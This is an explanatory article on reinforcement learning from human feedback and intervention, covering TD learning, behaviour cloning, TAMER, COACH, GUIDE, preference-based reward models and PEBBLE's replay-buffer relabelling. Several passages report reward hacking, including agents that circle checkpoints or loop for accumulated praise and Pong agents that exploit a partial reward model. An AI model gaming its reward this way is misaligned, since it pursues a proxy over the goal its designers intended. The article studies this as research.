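# Learning from human feedback and intervention in reinforcement learning, including proxy value propagation

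## What does it mean to teach an agent while it trains?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the standard form, a programmer defines the reward in advance and the agent practises alone. Human-in-the-loop methods add a person to the training, who may rate what the agent does, compare one attempt with another, or take over the controls and show it something better. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on simulated cars and robot arms. The example here is a simulated car learning to reach a destination across town.

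### States, rewards and values

The car's state at each moment includes its position, speed and camera view. The agent picks an action, here a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually a neural network in current systems. The simulator then moves the car to the next state and returns a single number called the reward, which might be 1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

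The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates how much discounting affects an agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to prefer the shorter route. With a discount factor of 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent effectively looks about two seconds ahead, which is a short time for a car approaching a junction.

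A Q value is a number assigned to an action in a state, normally the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q values only has to take the action with the highest one. If there are only a few possible actions, the program can compare them all. Steering is continuous, so the usual approach is to train the policy network to output the action that the Q network scores highest.

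The agent begins with more or less arbitrary Q values and has to correct them. It could wait for the end of each drive and add up the rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects them after every step instead, using the agent's own estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the drive. In the version called Q-learning the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

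where s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets how far each correction goes.

Suppose the car is one block short of the last turning, and the Q value of going straight is 0.50. The car goes straight, receives a reward of 0 and reaches the turning, where the best action has a Q value of 0.90. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is 0.31 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.531.

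Over many such updates, value spreads backwards from the goal. Murphy shows this with a toy corridor that has three positions and a reward of 1 at one end. After the first run, only the final step has any value, which is 1. After the second run, the step before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the step before that has 0.81. The same updates will spread any value entered in the table, whatever its source. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) use this in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, where the values entered come from a person's behaviour instead of a reward.

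The procedure is less stable with a neural network than with a table. The network's own output helps set the target, so every change to the network also moves the target. According to Murphy, the values can diverge when three things are combined: an approximating function such as a neural network, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and learning from actions that another policy chose. Most methods for learning from interventions combine all three. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a second copy of the network that changes more slowly.

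Driving experience is hard to collect, so many agents keep past experience in a store called a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. This way, each step can be used in many updates. Random batches also make training steadier because they mix moments from different drives, while neighbouring moments look much alike.

The buffer holds actions from older versions of the policy, which an on-policy method cannot use directly because it needs data from the current policy. An off-policy method can learn from experience gathered by earlier versions or by somebody else. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, whatever the driver did next. When a person grabs the wheel, an off-policy agent can therefore store those seconds beside its own and learn from both. If human feedback defines the reward, the stored rewards go out of date as feedback accumulates. *PEBBLE*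 (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) handles this by relabelling, which means recomputing the reward of all stored experience.

### Rewards written by hand

All of this assumes that the reward is right. A reward for arrival alone is correct but nearly useless to an untrained agent, which may crash many times before it first reaches the destination by chance. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards and must decide how to weigh them, including how many seconds of smooth driving are worth one crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists rewards for progress towards a goal, for pointing along the road and for smooth steering, as well as a small bonus for each moment without a collision.

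People are bad at designing reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared the total reward that published reward functions would give two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total. By a rough estimate, none of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one came from a racing game, where real-world safety matters little. A partial defence of lenient rewards is that a heavy collision penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start low and rise as the driving improves. That is reasonable, but it gives the designer one more thing to tune. Tuning was already normal practice,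 as all eight groups that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably.

An agent can also exploit a gap in a reward that looks sensible, which researchers call reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a reward for average speed, meant to keep traffic flowing, that could lead cars to block highway on-ramps. In a racing task, an agent may circle through the same checkpoints for points and never finish. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, and suspect that trial-and-error tuning had already removed the worst ones.

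Training can also be dangerous. A simulated crash does no harm, but on a real road, an agent that learns only from reward has to hit things to learn that hitting them is bad. Peng and colleagues cite this danger and the large number of attempts reinforcement learning needs among their reasons for putting a person in charge during training.

Human feedback can correct a written reward rather than replace it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn the correction from comparisons between pairs of attempts. In their experiments, a simulated teacher made the comparisons, and correcting the written reward took substantially fewer of them than learning a reward from scratch. In other methods, called reward-free, the agent receives no reward from the environment and learns only from human signals.

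### Copying a recorded driver

Behaviour cloning uses supervised training to copy recordings of a person driving. For each recorded state, the program compares the policy's action with the person's and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference. This needs no reward, and the car does not have to crash during training.

The weakness is that the recording contains few examples of how to get back from the edge of the lane, because a good driver keeps to the middle. The cloned car drifts a little, encounters a slightly unfamiliar view, steers slightly worse and drifts further. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the agent encounters when it acts alone is called distribution shift.

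*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the classic result on how mistakes can accumulate when a policy trained on human demonstrations acts on its own. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the human visited, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, whereas independent mistakes would give only Tε. The extra factor of T appears because the first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case the policy makes a mistake at every step after it. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a trained car that makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. At an error rate of one in 10,000, independent mistakes would come to 0.12 over a minute, while the worst-case formula allows 144.

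*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that this worst-case quadratic growth in error is avoidable if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. The error then grows only linearly with the length of the task, provided that the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy, flexible enough to represent the expert, for all time steps. Under those conditions, live access to the expert is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions.

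Imitation can do worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert goes wrong, even though the expert is also smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves. The copy's error when acting alone exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This is compatible with the result of Foster and colleagues, which requires the policy to match the expert's actions in a very strict sense. Such a match is feasible for a choice between left and right but not for a steering angle, where a learned value almost never exactly equals the human one. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid the problem, including policies that commit to a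 short sequence of actions at a time and recordings that cover a wide enough range of states.

Breadth of data seems to have made a large difference in Kieto's project. A car trained on about seven minutes of manual driving followed the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. The final version learned from 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The autopilot chooses its turns at random, so a program checked which turn the car had made in each run and kept the run only if more examples of that turn were needed. The car trained on these runs drove for hours without a collision, though with no other traffic on the road. So cloning can be enough when the recordings cover the situations the car will meet, but it is hard to know whether they do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a low copying error does not show that they do, because the error is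 measured only on the recorded states.

Besides distribution shift, a policy that copies people can fail because people act on memories and intentions that no camera records. In robot tasks, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that these unrecorded influences mattered more than compounding errors for how long a policy should act before taking a new observation.

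Ross and colleagues address distribution shift by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, so that the training data include the lane's edge as well as its middle. The learner's extra loss then grows in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. However, the method requires the expert to be available during training.

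### What a person can tell the agent

A person who is available can help in several ways, and they ask for rather different abilities.

| Signal | What the person does | What the agent receives | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Marks an action or a stretch of driving as good or bad, or scores it | A yes-or-no label or a number for that behaviour | Judge by a steady standard |
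| Comparison | Watches two short clips and picks the better one | A label for the pair: first, second or equal | Recognise better driving, without having to drive |
| Intervention with correction | Takes the controls and drives until the trouble is over | The moment of takeover, the action the person overrode and the action the person performed | Spot trouble in time and drive well |

If a car drifts towards the kerb and a person rates this as bad, the agent learns that something is wrong, but not which way to steer. People also find it hard to put a reliable number on behaviour, so Lee and colleagues prefer to ask which of two clips is better, which is much easier to answer. Each such request is called a preference query. One answer carries very little information, so a network called a reward model is trained on the answers to predict how good any behaviour is, including behaviour the person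 never saw. In the earlier work that Lee and colleagues build on, people judged less than one per cent of the agent's experience.

Comparisons also work where the teacher could not do the task. Peng and colleagues mention a simulated legged robot that needs an exact torque at every joint. Nobody can control it by hand, but a person can see in which of two attempts it walks better. Developers also use comparisons to train language models, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

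An intervention gives the agent more information, because it shows both what to avoid and what to do instead. In Peng and colleagues' setup, a person holds down a button to take control of the car. The program still records the action the agent would have taken, but the car follows only the person's action. They describe the person's decision as a function I(s, a), which equals 1 if the person overrides the agent's action a in state s and 0 if the person does not. They treat a 0 as agreement, although people sometimes miss mistakes.

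### Active and passive involvement

Peng and colleagues separate these methods by whether the person can step in while the agent is acting. In active human involvement, the person watches the agent and may intervene at any moment. In passive human involvement, the person answers the agent's requests or judges its behaviour afterwards. Comparisons are passive, and so are ratings, even live ones, because a rating arrives after the car has acted. Taking the wheel is active if the person decides when to do it, and passive if the car drives until its own program requests help.

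For a real car, the distinction between active and passive involvement matters mainly for safety. Peng and colleagues argue that passive methods leave the risk unbounded, since an agent that does not recognise danger will not ask for help with it. But active involvement requires someone who can drive to watch the whole time, whereas a teacher who compares clips can answer a batch of queries in one sitting and leave the agent to train alone between batches. In a simulator, nobody gets hurt, so safety matters much less and the choice depends more on how much the agent learns from each minute of a person's time.

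## How does an agent learn from a person's approval and disapproval?

A person watching the simulated car can teach it with only two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method of this kind called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers now train language models, describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble the modern ones.

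### Predicting the rating

TAMER is reward-free. The agent fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the person would rate action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. With a separate table entry for each state and action, the update after a rating h is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the next state. In practice, Knox and Stone predicted ratings with a weighted sum of features of the state and action, so a rating in one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones. If the person presses neither key, the model doesn't change, because the person may be distracted or satisfied.

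The agent does not need to try random actions. If the car keeps turning into a dead end, disapproval lowers the prediction for that turn until another action has a higher prediction, and the car tries that action instead. This works as long as the person knows which actions are good.

TAMER uses only immediate ratings because the person has already considered an action's future consequences when rating it. When a car moves into the correct lane for a turn, the person can approve at once, knowing where the lane leads, whereas an agent that learns from reward has to discover this by passing value back from the destination. Knox and Stone therefore set the discount factor to zero, which turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning.

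In tests of TAMER, at least a quarter of the human trainers could not program. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game these agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Most automatic methods had learned almost nothing by then, although the best of them cleared more than 500,000 lines after about 3,000 games. Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. TAMER's advantage was smaller here, as a well-tuned reinforcement learning agent caught up after about five attempts and did somewhat better than the agents of the five worst trainers.

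### Which action was the rating for?

In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece a second, so it can apply each rating to its latest move. In Mountain Car, it acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds, so the agent has already taken another action by the time a rating arrives.

TAMER handles this by spreading each rating over recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution f for the person's delay. If an action was in progress from t₁ to t₂ seconds before the rating, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls in that interval:

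credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the person presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the person to have reacted. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program weights the features of these actions by their credit, compares the resulting prediction with the rating, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

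### Why adding up ratings can make an agent circle

People mostly praise, which is a problem for an agent that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of future ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 gave more praise than criticism, while the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers mostly praised agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

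Suppose a person gives the car an average rating of 0.5 per step for driving neatly around a block. The destination is three steps away, and the person would give 1, 1 and then a generous 10 for arriving. After that the drive ends, and so do the ratings. The total for each choice depends on the discount:

| Discount γ | Drive to the destination | Circle the block forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | No limit |
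| 0.99 | 11.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, which is normal in reinforcement learning, circling is worth more than four times as much as arriving. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A larger rating for arrival would help in this case, but without discounting, no finite rating would be enough.

To see whether this happens in practice, Knox and Stone took the rating models that 19 people had produced on Mountain Car and trained new agents to maximise the sum of the predicted ratings. Without discounting, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, but each collected more predicted praise than it did when it considered only immediate ratings. They watched five of these agents, and all five went in circles.

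However, those people had trained agents that considered only immediate ratings, and they might have rated differently if they had seen the agent circling. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent live in a small maze, with one of five discount factors. People adapted by giving relatively more criticism when the discount factor was high, but success still fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very clear (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been due to chance.

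The problem arises partly because praise stops at the goal. *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards* describes later experiments in which the task continued after the agent reached the goal. This change reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, and agents could then also learn successfully from future ratings.

A robot's appearance may also affect how much people praise it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to rate recordings of a robot arm with either a cute face or a plainer one. The average ratio of praise to criticism was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plainer one, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The researchers also tested a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into criticism when a person's ratings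 disagree with the task reward. This helped in a small game, but it needs a written reward, which TAMER was designed to do without.

### Ratings that depend on the current policy

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed judgement of an action, although Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's moves followed a script. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden squares, others an alright dog that took a safe detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

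People rated each step from −50 to 50. Everyone saw the same first step in the third round, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So on average, people praised the detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a rating is therefore closer to an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

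A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average Q value of the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes them. Suppose the car is approaching a parked van, and the Q values are 0 for hitting it, 5 for braking hard and 10 for steering around it. If the car almost always hits the van, V is close to 0 and braking has an advantage of about 5, so braking deserves praise. Once the car almost always steers around it, V is close to 10 and braking has an advantage of about −5. Steering now has an advantage near 0, which would explain why people praise less as training goes on. They may also get tired.

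The dog experiment fits this idea only roughly. The alright dog repeated its earlier behavior in the third round, so its advantage should have been about zero, but people rated it well below zero.

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no model of the ratings and changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

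The policy π gives the probability of each action, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, f is the rating and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. A positive rating therefore makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same condition for a version that also spreads ratings over earlier actions. But a person can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it, so real ratings will not match the advantages exactly.

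One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action 30 times a second. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. For one of these, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach at once, but TAMER cannot apply a rating to such a long stretch of actions. For the other, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and TAMER forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues think it forgets because it treats each rating as the value its model should predict. If a burst of key presses has raised the predicted rating for staying still to 5, a single press worth 1 lowers the prediction, even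 though the person meant it as praise. In one test, this made the robot drive off. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The trainer knew both algorithms well, though, so other people might not have got the same results.

COACH also has to account for the trainer's delay in responding. In the robot experiment, it assigned each rating to the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier and, with fading weight, to the actions before that. The weight halved about every half second for an ordinary rating, but took almost four minutes to halve for a special rating of 4, so that the trainer could reward everything the robot had done in the session. Deep COACH, the neural-network version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), needed a delay of just over a second, so the right setting varies with the task and the trainer.

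### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

The original TAMER relied on features chosen by a programmer. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the original's simple model with a neural network that could learn from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Bowling was hard for reinforcement learning at the time, and several leading methods scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

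A person cannot supply enough ratings to train a large image network from scratch. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without any ratings, to compress two successive screens into 100 numbers, and then used the ratings to train only a small network on top. The agent stored every rating in a replay buffer and reused it many times, so that it could update its model more often than the person gave ratings.

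Nine people each played two games, practised giving ratings for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, which produced roughly 1,000 ratings. After seven minutes of training, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers, and after 15 minutes their average was higher than a professional game tester's score. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainer. The original TAMER, trained by nine other people, learned nothing useful from the same screens, and neither did two standard reinforcement learning methods in the same 15 minutes.

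The experiment also showed that people do not always judge an action by its likely consequences. Many trainers waited to see how many pins fell before they pressed a key, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues got better results when they spread the credit evenly over about four seconds than when they concentrated it in the first second. An even spread works for a game with one important decision every few seconds, but in traffic it would give credit to many actions that the person had not meant to rate.

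### Continuous ratings and models that take over

The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this research as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. But one of the most successful recent methods treats it as an ordinary reward. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues let people rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and added each rating to the task reward. They used a discount factor of 0.99, although Knox and Stone's results suggest avoiding one that high.

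In two of GUIDE's three tasks, the agent searched a maze for a treasure or a moving opponent. It lost 1 point at each step and the ratings ran from −1 to 1, so even constant praise could only cancel that loss. This probably protected the agents from the circling problem, since a lap could never earn a positive total. Each attempt at finding the treasure also ended within 15 seconds.

While the person rates, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and it takes over when the person leaves. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 people who had no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. According to the follow-up work on GUIDE, that makes it the largest human study of real-time ratings. Each person rated the agent for ten minutes per task, and the network then supplied ratings for another ten. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm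 with task reward alone, and it reached the same success rate in half the time. GUIDE also did much better than a version of Deep TAMER, but that version received no task reward, so the difference cannot be attributed to continuous ratings alone. In a modified version of Bowling, all the methods performed about equally.

Moving a mouse still takes attention. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used brain signals instead. For each signal, a network estimated the probability that the person had noticed a mistake, and the rating was 1 minus that probability. A simulated robot arm trained on these ratings and some task reward did about as well as one trained on a detailed hand-written reward. However, the signals were recorded from 12 people in an earlier experiment, none of whom had watched this arm.

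Who decides when to give a rating may also matter. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people rated a robot moving near them in virtual reality. The ratings they volunteered matched how safe they had felt better than the ratings they gave when the system asked. People can also rate recorded clips afterwards, which avoids the problem of reaction time. Eight people did this in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), and agents trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

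A model that rates the agent in a person's place also reproduces that person's inconsistencies. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the data from the 50 people and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. A model trained to match all these ratings has no consistent target. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal, much as people judged the virtual dog by its past behaviour.

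Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows, in which a person's standard should hardly change. Each window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher rating counts as the better one unless the two ratings are almost equal. With the 15 people who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests, a model trained on these pairs beat GUIDE's model in all three tasks. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then let the 50 people's models vote on each pair, which gave the best results, even better than a reward that experts had designed for the mazes. However, the vote in each maze task required more than eight hours of human ratings, compared with ten minutes for a single trainer.

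## How does an agent learn from comparisons, and why relabel its past experience?

Ji and Chen collected people's ratings and later turned them into comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons from the start because they found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. A person watches two one- to two-second clips of the agent and picks the better one, calls them equal or marks them as impossible to compare. The program discards the impossible pairs and trains a reward model on the rest. Meanwhile, the agent practises with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as its reward at every step. The person keeps receiving new clips to compare as the agent improves.

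### From comparisons to a reward

An answer such as "the first clip is better" contains no number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. The reward model r̂ assigns a reward to each step, and the sum over a clip is the clip's total, R. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

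P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)], with R = Σ r̂(s, a) over the steps of the clip

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here, two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

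loss = −[y₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + y₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

summed over all the answers so far. If the person prefers clip 1, y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0. If the person prefers clip 2, the values are the other way round, and for a tie both are 0.5.

Suppose the simulated car stops smoothly behind a bus in the first clip and brakes late in the second, and the reward model gives the clips totals of 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73 per cent. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person prefers the first clip, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if they prefer the second. The unexpected answer also changes the model more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals is 0.73 in size, almost three times the 0.27 for the expected answer.

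The person doesn't say which moment in a clip mattered, so the reward model has to infer this from many pairs, using patterns such as late braking in the clips that keep losing. TAMER had a similar problem in matching ratings to actions, but the person's reaction time doesn't matter here because each answer applies to a whole clip.

Comparisons also cannot determine whether an ordinary step is worth 1 or −1, because adding the same constant to every step's reward raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. Knox and Stone's circling agents showed how much this can matter when a task can end early. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because an ending gives the agent a hint about the goal, such as that a robot should not fall over.

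The formula implies that people almost never choose the wrong clip when the difference is large, but they make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The model therefore also assumes that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73 per cent in the example to 71.

### What people could teach in 2017

The teachers were mostly contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a scripted teacher, which always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. But on a task with a four-legged robot, people did better than the script because their instructions were to prefer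 clips in which the robot stood upright.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the game's own score rarely overtook anyone by chance. People favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single training run, so luck may account for some of the differences.

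The people also have to keep answering questions throughout training. When the scripted teacher answered questions only about early behaviour, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But the agents needed a great deal of experience, partly because they were trained with on-policy algorithms. The researchers chose these because the reward model changes whenever new answers arrive, and on-policy algorithms work better with a changing reward. An off-policy agent would need less experience, but its replay buffer would be full of rewards from earlier versions of the reward model.

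### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE, a method from Lee and colleagues, makes off-policy learning possible by relabelling the replay buffer. It also changes what the agent does before it first asks a human for a comparison.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and a person who compares two clips of random twitching can say little about the task. PEBBLE therefore starts with a period of exploration without any queries, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The aim is to raise the state entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's states are spread:

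H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of visiting state s, and E is the average over visited states. Computing this exactly is usually impossible, so the agent uses distances between states instead. Its exploration reward is

r_explore(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th closest state to s in the replay buffer. A state in a crowded region has close neighbours and earns little, while a state far from anything in the buffer earns a lot. In the experiments this period lasted 10,000 steps, after which the buffer held a variety of movements to ask about.

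Next, the program chooses its preference queries. Ideally it would ask the question whose answer would improve the agent most, but finding that question would mean considering everything the agent might do after each possible answer. Lee and colleagues mostly used a simpler rule, which was to draw many random pairs of clips and keep those for which the predicted preference was closest to 50–50. Christiano and colleagues had earlier trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If two clips are equally good, three models may all predict a tie, and then the first rule would select the pair even though the answer would add little information, while the second would favor pairs on which the models disagree.

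After the teacher answers a batch of these queries, the program updates the reward model with the formula and loss above. It then recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer. The first relabelling also replaces the rewards from the exploration period, so the agent can learn the task from experience it collected before it had any information about the task.

Finally, the agent updates its Q network and policy on random batches from the relabelled buffer and collects new experience. The algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method that adds a bonus for varied actions. After a set number of steps, the program collects another batch of comparisons and the cycle repeats.

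### What goes wrong with old rewards

Suppose that in the first few comparisons, the better clips happened to show the car driving fast. The early reward model gives 0.8 for speeding down a narrow street, and the buffer stores that number. Later the person repeatedly prefers slower driving on such streets, and the new model gives −0.4 for the same step. The value of the next state is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the TD targets are:

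| Reward used | Calculation | TD target for speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reward from the old model | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Relabelled reward from the new model | −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

If slowing down has a Q value of 0.6, speeding has a higher value than that under the stored reward and a lower one under the relabelled reward. The person has already corrected the reward model, but without relabelling, the old experience keeps the reward it was given before the correction.

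New experience would carry the new reward, but it makes up only a small part of the buffer. If nine out of ten similar steps still carry the old reward, training pulls the Q value towards the average target, 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.13. The car would keep speeding until enough new steps had diluted the old ones. Relabelling removes the conflict immediately, and it takes only some computing and no new answers from the person. The next state's value of 0.5 may also depend on outdated rewards. Relabelling does not change it directly, but later TD updates correct it as they spread the new rewards backwards.

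### How well PEBBLE worked

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE mainly with a scripted teacher, on three simulated walking and running tasks and six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. They ran each experiment ten times. For comparison, they rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm and called this version Preference PPO.

On the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries performed as well as SAC with the true reward. Preference PPO, with up to 2,100 queries, still did worse than the same on-policy algorithm with the true reward. These comparisons are fairer than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because SAC learns from experience more efficiently whatever the source of the reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on all six robot-arm tasks. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 1,400 answers would take one to two hours.

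To test which parts mattered, the researchers added them one at a time on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Relabelling made a large difference, and the exploration period improved the results further. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three tasks. Preference PPO is on-policy and cannot reuse the experience from exploration, so part of the benefit comes from having better clips to compare.

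Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing pairs at random for the four-legged robot, but no better on the two easier tasks. The agent learned more per answer from longer clips than from single steps. Christiano and colleagues had found the same, and noted that people take a while to understand even a very short clip, so slightly longer clips take them almost no extra time.

In the trials with human teachers, Lee and colleagues did the teaching themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They used 50 answers to teach a cart to swing a pole around and a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 answers to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. The drop is impressive, but in both cases the teachers knew the algorithm well, and nobody measured the quality of the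 backflips on a common scale.

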